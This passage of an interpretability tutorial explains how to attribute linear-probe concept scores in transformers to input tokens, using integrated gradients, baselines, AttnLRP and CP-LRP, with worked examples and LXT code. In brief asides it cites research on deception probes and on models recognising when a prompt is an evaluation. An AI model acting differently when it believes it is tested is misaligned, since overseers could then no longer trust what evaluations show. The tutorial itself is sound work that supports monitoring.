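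One could instead fit such coefficients to changes in a concept score. They would take the place of V_j, but each head would have one coefficient for all tokens. In the worked example, no coefficient could make "dreadful" count more toward the concept than "Marlowe", because the single head attends more to "Marlowe". A positive coefficient would keep that order, and a negative one would make both tokens count against the concept. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, select heads by their behaviour instead, keeping those that follow certain grammatical relations or always attend to the same relative position.

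### What clipping loses

Most obviously, clipping removes evidence against the concept. If a reviewer calls a film "dreadful in places but charming", a head may copy +1.2 from "dreadful" and −0.9 from "charming". After clipping, the attribution contains only "dreadful", which makes the low total of 0.3 hard to understand.

The 2021 method clips each head before averaging, so it can also credit tokens that had no net effect. If one head copies +2 from a token and another copies −2, the two cancel in the residual stream, but their clipped average is 1. Chefer and colleagues had found a version of this fault in plain rollout, where contributions that should cancel can produce a high score.

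In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) used an image classifier to compare the clipped version with one that keeps the signs and one that uses absolute values. In pictures of two kinds of animal, the signed version gave positive values to the target animal and negative values to the other one. The clipped version often gave some positive attention to the other animal and to more of the background. The version with absolute values highlighted both animals without distinguishing them.

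For images with a single object, the signed version performed poorly and sometimes pointed to the background. Cui and colleagues argue that all 1,000 classes draw on the same part of such an image, so no other class clearly competes with the target. They got better results when they added a second class and used the contrast between the two logits as the target. A difference-of-means direction is already a contrast between texts with and without the concept. The signed version might therefore work better for concept scores than for single logits, although this is a conjecture.

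Keeping the signs causes a different problem when layers are multiplied. Suppose the insult had instead lowered the score at "platform" by 0.5, again through the quotation mark. Attention times gradient would be −0.5 for both steps, and their product would be +0.25, which is the wrong sign for the insult. Clipping avoids this error by discarding the path. A single layer involves no such product, so there is little reason to clip.

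### Splitting internal features and probes by source position

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used direct contributions to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders, so their targets were inside the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned directions. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and did most of their analysis on GPT-2 Small.

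Before its final nonlinearity, each feature is a dot product between a learned vector and the head outputs, plus a bias, so it has the same form as a concept score. With the attention weights held fixed, it splits exactly into one term per source position. Kissane and colleagues call this decomposition direct feature attribution by source position.

This helped Kissane and colleagues with a well-known puzzle about GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model correctly completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks the repeated name with some kind of positional signal, but not what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that mattered for the choice, and all three seemed to respond to repeated words whose earlier copy had come before or after "and". Attribution traced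 a related feature in layer 3 to the earlier copy of the word, which almost always came right after "and" or "or". This suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. In one experiment, they replaced the relevant attention outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra words but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing those outputs entirely. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The replacement experiments confirmed the hypothesis that inspecting the features had suggested.

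The same task shows that direct contributions leave out a token's effect on where later heads attend. According to the earlier research, the second "John" matters because it causes later heads to attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", which they then copy. An attribution with fixed attention weights would credit "Mary" for what the heads copied but give the second "John" no credit for shifting their attention.

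Popovič and Färber use a similar split for their probe of relations between named entities, such as a bridge that "crosses" a river, and call it TokenScore (April 2026). The probe's inputs are not entries of the residual stream but individual entries of the outputs of attention heads, from many layers. Every input x_m is therefore a sum of parts x_m(j), one from each source position, and

TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m x_m(j).

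ΔW is the probe's weight vector for the relation it predicted, minus a weighted average of the vectors for all other relations. The average is weighted by a softmax over the other relations' logits, so the relations with the highest logits count most. A positive TokenScore means that the position supplied evidence for the predicted relation over the others.

Popovič and Färber tested the method on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Qwen3 with 4 billion. Each prompt contained a text with blanks in place of names, and they took the measurement just before the model wrote the second name. The probes, trained on five examples of each of 16 possible relations, had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 67% to 72%.

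In an easier version of the task, with five relations, the evidence was spread over several positions. A probe given everything the heads had copied was about 90% accurate, compared with about 65% for a probe given only what they had copied from the last token of the first name. Chance accuracy was 20%.

Popovič and Färber compared TokenScore with gradient times activation and with average attention weights. When the probe was right, TokenScore was more often highest on words that expressed the relation, such as "crosses". They made this comparison by reading examples, so it shows only that the results look plausible. TokenScore was also high for "Bridge", a word that often appears in texts about crossing rivers but does not express the relation itself.

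The probe might therefore rely on typical vocabulary. To test this, Popovič and Färber measured how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation in the training examples and compared these lexical scores with TokenScore. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115, depending on the model. They counted an error as consistent with a lexical shortcut if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of errors met both conditions.

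These numbers make it unlikely that most errors come from simple word matching, but they may understate the role of vocabulary. Characteristic words received between 47% and 49% of the positive TokenScore, but this share is hard to judge without knowing what share of all words were characteristic. The lexical scores must also have been noisy, with only five examples per relation. And if an early layer had copied information about "crosses" to the comma after it, that word's TokenScore would be assigned to the comma, and the correlation would fall even though the probe was responding to the word.

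### From source positions to input tokens

The comma illustrates the main limitation of direct contributions. By the time a late layer reads from a position, the vector there already contains information from earlier tokens. In a real example, Kissane and colleagues took the most active feature in layer 10 at the end of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" and split its activation by source position. "Is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31, and "Dave" only 0.11.

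Repeating the procedure further back showed that part of the signal at "is" came from a feature in layer 2 that responds to words following "Dave". The model had apparently moved information about Dave to "is" and then read it from there, so 0.11 understates how much "Dave" mattered.

It is unclear how much more, because the trace covers only a fraction of the signal. The residual-stream feature that led back to "Dave" accounted for 0.06 of the 0.52 at "is". The largest single part, 0.13, was reconstruction error, the activation that the autoencoder did not capture. In addition, the main input to the traced feature was an MLP, and this recursive method passes only through attention layers because MLPs are not linear.

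*DePass* (2025) tracks each token's contribution during the forward pass, so it doesn't need the backward search. It splits the vector at every position into one component for each input token and carries these components through the layers. At the readout position, their dot products with w add up to the concept score, so each token has a share even if its information passed through several other positions. However, every position needs as many vectors as there are tokens in the text, and the shares depend on how the method divides the output of each nonlinear step. The more common approach is to carry the gradient of s back to the token embeddings.

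## Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Backpropagating the gradient to the token embeddings traces the concept signal through every layer below the readout, so in the harassment report the insult itself can receive a share of the attribution. Unlike direct contributions, the gradient also includes a token's influence on where later heads attend.

### Gradient times input

Let x_j be the embedding of token j, which is the residual stream at position j before the first layer, and let g_j be the gradient of the concept score s with respect to x_j.

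Suppose one replaced x_j with another vector x′_j. If s were a linear function of x_j, its drop would be exactly

g_j · (x_j − x′_j).

In a real model this is a first-order Taylor estimate, which is good for small changes and less reliable for large ones. Setting x′_j to zero gives g_j · x_j, or gradient times input. The dot product sums over the embedding's entries, so each token gets one signed number. The length of g_j alone measures how sensitive the score is to the token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the score.

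The estimate can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing a whole word. One reason is saturation. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2025) notes that the gradient can shrink when a model is confident, even for a critical token. Taking the concept score before the sigmoid removes one source of saturation, but the attention softmax can still saturate. Suppose a head divides its attention between an insult with V = 4 and a neutral word with V = 0, and the insult's attention score is higher by 5. The insult gets a weight of 0.993, so F is 3.97. Multiplying the gradient with respect to this gap by 5 gives an estimated drop in F of only 0.13 if the gap were closed, but F would actually drop by 1.97, to 2.

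Gradients in deep models are also noisy, meaning they can differ greatly between nearly identical inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient is a good guide to the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and a user usually can't tell how linear a given model is.

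Normalisation causes a more drastic failure. Gradient times input, g_j · x_j, is the rate at which s changes as x_j is scaled up, and scaling up a vector does not change the output of RMSNorm. So if an embedding affects the readout only through a normalised branch, its gradient times input is zero, however important the token is. In the film review, putting RMSNorm before the attention head would give "Marlowe", "dreadful" and "film" 0 each, even if the concept score stayed at 1.4.

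The cancellation is not exact in a full-size model, because each embedding also bypasses the first layer through the residual stream and mixes with the layers' outputs. Stretching an embedding changes its share of that mixture. Even so, the sum of g_j · x_j over all tokens is only the effect of stretching every embedding at once, which may be far smaller than s.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The path along which it averages gradients is a straight line from the embeddings of the reference input, or baseline, x′ to the actual embeddings x. All tokens move together, and token j's share is

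IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ g_j(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. Averaging helps with saturation because the path includes points where the response has not yet flattened out.

The method also satisfies completeness: the shares add up to the change in the concept score between the baseline and the text. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate

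ds/dα = Σ_j (x_j − x′_j) · g_j(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

s(x) − s(x′) = Σ_j IG_j.

Every share is proportional to w, so doubling the length of w doubles all the shares and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. The scale problem of attention rollout therefore does not arise here.

In practice, a finite sum replaces the integral:

1. Run the model on the text up to layer L and record the score s(x).
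2. Choose a baseline embedding for each token and record the score s(x′).
3. Divide the path into m equal intervals. At the midpoint of each, run the model on the interpolated embeddings and carry the gradient of s back to them.
4. Average the m gradients at each position, multiply the average entry by entry by x_j − x′_j, and sum over the entries.
5. Add up the shares of all tokens and compare the total with s(x) − s(x′). If they differ by more than about 5%, increase m.

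*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) adopts the 5% threshold from the original work. With a concept score, a text and its baseline can have nearly equal scores, so even a tiny error can be a large percentage of the difference. It is safer to compare the error with the gap between the two class averages.

The number of steps needed depends on the purpose. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tried 50 to 1,000 steps in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Using more than 50 steps barely changed the results of tests that remove the most important words, but the error in the total kept falling until about 300 steps. Nguyen and colleagues used 5 steps on language models, where they needed only the three tokens with the most positive shares and the three with the most negative.

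Text that is the same in every prompt, such as a system prompt, should have the same embeddings in the baseline as in the input. Its share is then zero, and the shares still add up to the change in the target between baseline and input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) traces which tokens make a model classify a prompt as a test, and instead sets the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero. This removes their shares from the total. Its target is the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment", but the output of a probe for evaluation awareness could be the target instead.

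Integrated gradients usually identifies influential words better than gradient times input. Sanyal and Ren compared the two on sentiment classifiers, using three models and three datasets. They replaced each method's top 20% of words with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. Integrated gradients caused the larger fall in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved BERT, and in one the methods were almost equal.

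However, completeness does not guarantee that the individual shares are right. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) discuss a theorem showing that methods that are both complete and linear in the target, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input. Their alternative learns a ranking of a model's internal components by intervening on them, and outperformed integrated gradients on a benchmark with logit differences as the target.

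### The film review again

For the worked example, assume that the query at the readout position stays fixed and that keys and values are linear in the embeddings, with no normalisation. Multiplying an embedding by α then multiplies both its attention score e_j and its value by α. By the product rule,

g_j · x_j = A_j V_j + e_j A_j(V_j − F).

The first term is the direct contribution, and the second is the score gradient multiplied by the attention score. For "Marlowe", the sum is 0 + ln 5 × (−0.70) = −1.13.

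With a zero baseline, integrated gradients averages the same kind of expression over the path. The attention weights start at one third each and move towards 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At fraction α, the weight of "Marlowe" is 5^α / (5^α + 3^α + 2^α), and its share is

−ln 5 × ∫₀¹ α · 5^α (4 · 3^α + 2^α) / (5^α + 3^α + 2^α)² dα ≈ −0.53.

| Source token | Direct contribution | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
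|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 0 | −1.13 | −0.53 |
| dreadful | 1.2 | 2.06 | 1.71 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

All values are zero at the baseline, so the concept score there is also zero and the integrated gradients add up to the full 1.4. The gradient times input attributions add up to about a quarter less.

Integrated gradients gives less weight to the attention that "Marlowe" takes from "dreadful", because the value of "dreadful" is close to zero near the start of the path, where losing attention has little effect. Of the 1.71 for "dreadful", about 1.28 comes from its value and 0.43 from the attention it attracts. If the attention weights were held fixed, both methods would give only the direct contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation builds on modifications of this kind.

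The example also shows why the algorithm uses midpoints. Four gradients taken at the midpoints give a total of 1.40, and four taken at the ends of the intervals give 1.32. With a single step at the end of the path, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input.

### Choosing the baseline

A zero baseline is the simplest choice, but it works badly with normalisation. Along a path from zero, an embedding changes only in length. Normalisation removes this change except very close to zero, where the tiny constant that RMSNorm adds under the square root to avoid dividing by zero still affects the result. If this constant is 10⁻⁶ and the entries of an embedding have a typical size of 0.1, the normalised vector reaches 89% of its final length by the end of the first of 50 equal steps. Most of the change in the score could happen within that step, which the sum represents with only one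 gradient. The check on the total would reveal the error, but adding more equal steps would reduce it slowly.

A baseline that points in a different direction from the word's embedding avoids this problem, because the normalised vector then turns gradually along the path. The average of all embeddings in the vocabulary is one such baseline.

Aghababaei and colleagues nonetheless got their best results with a baseline of zeros. They used BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. In their baselines, they replaced each word embedding with zeros, the padding embedding, the mask embedding or the average embedding. The special tokens at either end kept their own embeddings and so received no attribution. In tests that removed or kept only the words with the largest attributions, zeros, padding and the average performed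 about equally well, and the mask was consistently worst by a small margin. Zeros may have worked because RoBERTa adds a position vector to every word embedding before normalising, so a zero embedding need not produce a zero vector. Models such as Llama add no position vector to the embeddings.

None of these baselines reliably had an agency score of zero, and the scores of the padding and average-embedding baselines varied with the length of the text. Aghababaei and colleagues preferred the baseline of zeros partly because its score was generally the lowest.

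A concept score often has no natural zero, so the shares explain only why the text scores higher or lower than its baseline. If a toxic text scored 102 and its baseline scored 110, the shares would add up to −8, and the words of the toxic text would seem to have made it less toxic overall.

Subtracting a reference activation from h, as relevance propagation may require, makes no difference here because the constant cancels out of s(x) − s(x′). The reference point must come from the baseline input x′ instead. A sensible test is to compare the baseline's score with the average score for texts without the concept, and to try another baseline if the two are far apart.

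The baseline can also be a real text. Arora and colleagues use a path between a prompt and a counterfactual version, so the shares account for the difference between their scores. For a toxicity score, the counterfactual could be a polite rewrite with the same number of tokens. Both ends of the path are then ordinary language, and the baseline's score has a clear meaning.

A paired baseline gives words common to both texts a share of exactly zero, because x_j − x′_j is zero for them. In the deception pairs that Bajwa and Poesio use, the system prompts differ in the words "honest" and "deceptive". If each is a single token, "deceptive" receives the whole difference in the deception score, however the model processes it. A paired baseline is therefore informative only when several words change.

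### Does a mask baseline need a model trained on masks?

Some models learn to restore words that a special mask token has replaced. Madsen and colleagues argue that the mask embedding is a good baseline for such models, because training makes it represent "no information at this position". Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model trained on texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked. Ordinary autoregressive models, which only predict the next token, have no equivalent baseline because they never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

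This is a good argument for using the mask as an endpoint, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the path. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states from training, but training includes only masks and real words, not the mixtures between them.

The closest experiment to attributing a concept score comes from protein design. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained a masked language model whose tokens are amino acids. One layer has a separate unit for each of 718 known concepts, such as aromaticity. To increase a concept, they find the 5% of tokens that lower it most, mask them, raise the concept's value, and let the model fill in the masked positions. They find these tokens using integrated gradients with a single step, multiplying the gradient of the concept's predicted value with respect to each token's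 embedding by the difference between that embedding and the mask embedding.

They tested several ways of choosing the tokens on 50 proteins and 14 concepts:

| How the tokens were chosen | Average change in the intended direction |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0218 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.0187 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0313 |
| Gradient times (input − mask) | 0.0435 |
| Masking each token in turn | 0.0459 |

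Using the mask instead of zero as the baseline closed most of the gap with masking each token in turn, and was around 100 times faster than masking. The length of the gradient did worse than chance, probably because it ignores whether a token raises or lowers the concept. These results favour gradients more than usual because Ismail and colleagues had added noise to the embeddings during training to make attributions more reliable, and because the experiment masks the chosen tokens, which is the change that a mask baseline estimates.

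RoBERTa was also trained on masked text, yet the mask was the worst baseline for BERTAgent. This may be because Ismail and colleagues took the gradient at the actual protein, while Aghababaei and colleagues followed the whole path from a fully masked text. RoBERTa's training masks only a small part of each text, so a fully masked one would have been unlike its training data. Training on masks therefore seems necessary for a mask baseline to be meaningful, but it isn't sufficient. For an autoregressive model, a paired prompt or the average embedding is easier to justify.

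### Paths that stay near real words

A point halfway between "good" and a padding token may be far from the embedding of any word, and the model's gradient there may be a poor guide to how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients keeps the path closer to real words. Starting from the actual word, the method picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It then adjusts any entry of the anchor that does not lie between the corresponding entries of the word and the baseline. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. Completeness still holds, because the chain-rule argument works for any smooth path between the same endpoints.

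In Sanyal and Ren's tests on sentiment classifiers, the new paths beat straight ones in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on long IMDB film reviews. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short reviews, replacing the top words found with straight paths lowered the log-probability by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.26 for the new paths.

It is less clear that closeness to real words explains the improvement. The correlation between closeness and the log-probability results averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave about 90% of the improvement for DistilBERT on IMDB, so searching for neighbours added little there. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes another curved path for the same kinds of classifiers. None of these experiments used a concept score.

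Using more points also makes the curved path longer, so the error in the total can grow instead of shrinking. Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting extra points halfway between existing ones. Doing this three times lowered it from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly weakened the log-probability results.

Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding while the other words keep their actual embeddings. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took about ten times as long as the standard method and improved results on only one of two measures, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. Because only one word moves, completeness makes its attribution equal to the drop in the score from masking that word. Masking the word and running the model once gives the same number without gradients.

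### Gradients from other internal directions

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, take the gradient of a quantity that is almost the same as a concept score. They project a token's activation at some layer on a vector v and differentiate the result with respect to that token's own embedding, which in our notation gives g_j for the readout token alone. The same backward pass would also have given the gradients for all earlier tokens, but they wanted a direction for steering the model rather than an attribution.

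Adding such gradients to the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, changed their predictions about ten times as much as adding sparse autoencoder feature directions. However, gradients derived from unrelated features pushed the output towards a target concept more strongly than gradients derived from the target's own feature. A large effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that a gradient isolates the concept it was derived from.

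*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) carries attributions through sparse features to the input tokens of a model that classifies patients as having Alzheimer's disease or not. The method measures each feature's importance to the diagnosis, multiplies it by the feature's gradient with respect to the input embeddings, and sums over all features. The same formula would give the gradient of a concept score if the entries of w replaced the importance scores and the activation's entries replaced the features. That gradient would still have to be multiplied by the embeddings to give each token a share of the score.

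Mamalakis and colleagues expected sparse features to make attributions more stable under small changes to the input. In the two-class task, the features alone made almost no difference. For patients with Alzheimer's, the instability score for gradient times activation was 5.61 without them and 5.63 with them. When a second network, trained partly to improve stability, rewrote the attributions, the score fell to 1.62 with the sparse features but only to 5.05 without them. The large improvement therefore depended on combining the two.

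## Layer-wise relevance propagation from a concept direction

Integrated gradients makes the shares add up, but it needs many passes and a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, avoids both by using a rule for each kind of operation in the network. Most of these rules are simple, but the rule for attention has two main versions, which can give quite different results.

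### Dividing the score layer by layer

LRP gives every unit in the network a relevance R, its share of the target. Each layer passes its relevance down to its inputs so that the total stays the same:

Σ R over one layer = Σ R over the layer below = s.

For a concept score, the entries of the activation h at the readout position start with the relevance

R(h_i) = w_i h_i,

which adds up to s. All other positions in that layer start with zero. From there, the relevance moves down to the token embeddings, and a token's share is the sum over the entries of its embedding.

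In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, y_k = Σ_i W_ki a_i + b_k. The epsilon rule divides the output's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that sum:

R(a_i) = Σ_k [W_ki a_i / (y_k + ε sign(y_k))] R(y_k).

Suppose one input contributes 6 to an output y, another contributes −2, and the bias contributes 1, so y = 5. If the output has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 12 and −4, and the bias gets 2. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero and absorbs a little relevance. The same rule applies to additions in the residual stream, where every weight is 1.

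In this example, a fifth of the relevance goes to the bias and doesn't reach any token. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts this relevance as preserved because one can treat the bias as an extra input that is always 1. But the tokens' relevance scores alone then add up to either less or more than s.

A variant called the gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise in image models. Achtibat and colleagues saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there. The epsilon rule suits a concept score because the gamma rule would give less weight to words that count against the concept.

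An activation function has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the relevance straight through:

R(input) = R(output).

Normalisation also uses the identity rule, treating the divisor as a fixed number. This avoids the cancellation that makes gradient times input vanish behind RMSNorm. A linear approximation that let the divisor vary would assign nearly all the relevance to a constant term and almost none to the tokens.

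Fixing the divisor also changes what the attribution measures. Removing part of a residual vector usually shortens it, and normalisation then enlarges whatever remains. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation. Edin and colleagues point out that a fixed divisor leaves it out, so the attribution measures what each part supplied before any rescaling.

### Two rules for attention

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. CP-LRP (short for conservative propagation), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. With only one attention layer below the readout, its shares are the direct contributions A_j V_j. In a deeper model, the relevance continues back through the MLPs and earlier attention layers to the embeddings.

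In the harassment report, CP-LRP would give the insult the whole 0.5 that travelled through the quotation mark to "platform". If w were four times as long, the insult would get 2, so CP-LRP avoids the scale problem of attention rollout. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with ALTI-Logit, which also fixes the attention weights but does not trace relevance back through MLPs. ALTI-Logit would therefore leave whatever an MLP adds at the readout position as a separate item, not assigned to any token.

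CP-LRP gives no credit to a token that only influences where attention goes, such as the second "John" in the sentence about John and Mary. AttnLRP was designed to include this influence. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. If o_p is one entry of the head's output and v_jp is the corresponding entry of the value at position j, the weight gets R(A_j) = Σ_p A_j v_jp R(o_p) / (2 o_p), and the value vector gets the same total.
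2. It passes the relevance of the weights back through the softmax to the attention scores: R(e_j) = e_j (R(A_j) − A_j Σ_m R(A_m)).
3. It divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. The key's half goes to source position j, and the query's half goes to the readout token.

The equal split agrees with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be switched on. The product stays at zero until both factors are on, so the one switched on second gets all the credit, and each factor is second in half the orders. Edin and colleagues use the same halving to correct double counting. In their example, an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the effect once through the query and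 again through the key.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Even if every attention score is zero, the softmax produces equal positive weights, so part of its output does not come from the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part, and the error of the linear approximation, to a hidden bias term. They argue that forcing conservation at this step can make the results numerically unstable. Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule is the same as gradient times input for that operation.

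Because of the equal split, AttnLRP discounts information that travelled through several attention layers. Suppose the two heads in the harassment report put nearly all their attention on a single position. Their softmaxes are then saturated, so almost no relevance gets through to the attention scores, and only the half that goes to the values remains. "Platform" passes 0.25 to the quotation mark, which passes 0.125 to the insult. Another word that contributed only 0.3, but reached "platform" in one step, would get 0.15 and rank above the insult. CP-LRP would correctly rank the insult higher.

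### The film review under both rules

In the film review, CP-LRP gives "Marlowe", "dreadful" and "film" their direct contributions of 0, 1.2 and 0.2.

AttnLRP first splits each contribution equally between the value and the attention weight, so the values get 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the weights get the same. The softmax rule then determines the relevance of the attention score of "Marlowe".

ln 5 × (0 − 0.5 × 0.7) = −0.56.

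Half of this goes to the key at "Marlowe" and half to the query. The same calculation for the other two tokens gives these results:

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP through values | AttnLRP through keys or query | AttnLRP total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| dreadful | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Readout token's query | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
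| Total | 1.4 | 0.70 | −0.16 | 0.54 |

The attention weights received a relevance of 0.70 and passed on −0.16, so the softmax's bias term absorbed the difference of 0.86, which is more than half of the concept score.

For a source token in this example, the AttnLRP formula simplifies to

½ A_j V_j + ¼ e_j A_j (V_j − F).

Gradient times input had the same two terms at full strength. AttnLRP therefore gives "Marlowe" exactly a quarter of the earlier −1.13.

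The second term contains the attention score e_j itself, which causes a problem. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the attention weights, the head's output and the concept score unchanged. It does change the attribution:

| Added to every attention score | Marlowe | dreadful | film | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
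| 0 | −0.28 | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.63 | 1.20 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.54 |

The total stays the same because the score gradients A_j(V_j − F) add up to zero. But "Marlowe" changes sign, and the share of "dreadful" nearly triples between the first row and the last.

A shared constant can occur in a real model when the vectors at all positions have a common component, which contributes equally to every key. If the constant instead comes from an explicit bias on the keys, the epsilon rule assigns that part to the bias, and the tokens' shares do not change. CP-LRP avoids this problem because it does not use the attention scores.

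The negative share of "Marlowe" correctly reflects that the name draws attention away from "dreadful", but its size depends partly on where the zero of the attention scores happens to lie. CP-LRP seems the safer default for a reviewer who wants to know which words supplied the toxicity. AttnLRP is worth adding when a word might matter mainly by directing attention, as negations and repeated names can.

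### One backward pass with altered gradients

Applying these rules literally would require a division at every layer. A change of variable removes most of them. Define a coefficient ρ for each unit by

R(a_i) = a_i ρ_i.

With ε set to zero, the linear rule becomes ρ(a_i) = Σ_k W_ki ρ(y_k), which is ordinary backpropagation. LRP is then gradient times input with a modified gradient. Arras and colleagues proved this for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and only a few operations need changes:

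| Operation | Rule | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | Epsilon rule with ε = 0 | None |
| Activation function g | Identity rule | Use g(a)/a instead of the derivative |
| Normalisation | Identity rule | Treat the divisor as constant |
| Attention weight × value | CP-LRP | Treat the weight as constant |
| Attention weight × value | AttnLRP | Halve both gradients |
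| Softmax | AttnLRP | None |
| Query × key | AttnLRP | Halve both gradients |

*How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of LXT, an open-source library for AttnLRP, derives the second row for SiLU, a common activation function. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, so SiLU(a)/a is the sigmoid of a. At a = −1, this factor is 0.27, while the true derivative is 0.07.

In Llama and many other recent models, the MLP also multiplies two vectors entry by entry, with one gating the other. The usual rule halves the gradient to each vector here too. Both vectors belong to the same token position, so this step moves no relevance between tokens.

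LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* gives working code for tracing a next-token logit through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To trace a concept score instead:

1. Apply the library's patch to the model, which replaces the gradients of the relevant operations. Turn off gradients for the model's parameters.
2. Look up the token embeddings and turn on gradients for them.
3. Attach a hook that saves the output of layer L, at the same point in the network where the probe got its training data.
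4. Run the text and take the saved activation at the readout position t.
5. Calculate s = w · h, with w in the model's own units and without the probe's offset or sigmoid.
6. Call the backward pass on s.
7. Multiply each embedding by its gradient and sum over the entries.

In code, the last four steps are short:

```python
h = model.model.layers[L].output[0, t].float()
s = torch.dot(w, h)
s.backward()
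relevance = (embeds * embeds.grad).float().sum(-1)
```

LXT's example passes the logit's own value to the backward call as the starting gradient, which multiplies all the relevance by the logit. This is harmless there because the code later rescales every layer to a maximum of 1. With a concept score s, the same call would multiply every share by s and reverse all the signs whenever s is negative. Calling the backward pass without an argument avoids this.

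The sum of the shares can reveal errors in the code, because with attention fixed and all the model's biases temporarily set to zero, it must equal s for the altered model, apart from rounding. AttnLRP's total will still fall short of s because of the softmax, so it is easier to check the CP-LRP version first.

The test matters because a faulty attribution can look convincing. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extended AttnLRP to image transformers that have no published rules for some of their operations, and used ordinary gradients for those operations. In five such models, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, since even a map that sums to zero has a maximum.

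The same backward pass also gives the relevance of every position at every layer, which is the saved activation times its gradient. An LXT example uses a prompt about cats and dogs that ends "My cats love to play with my", which the model continues with "dogs". In the first layers, "cats", "dogs", the start-of-text marker and the final "my" have relevance. In later layers, only the last token does. The start marker's relevance later becomes negative. In the harassment report, such a trace could show relevance moving back from "platform" to the quotation mark and then to the insult, which a single heatmap of input tokens cannot show.

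Earlier work has started LRP from internal quantities. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain single neurons in the language model Phi-1.5, which amounts to choosing a w with only one nonzero entry. A neuron in layer 17 responded most to sentences about cold weather, and attributing its activation identified the words responsible. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a better one. This difference is the dot product of the final activation with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, so it has the same form as a concept score. One of the paper's benchmarks had prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens, about the length of a monitored conversation that a reviewer might face.

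### When the grouping of a calculation matters

The relevance rules follow the steps of a network's calculation, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different attributions. This violates implementation invariance, which integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores both satisfy.

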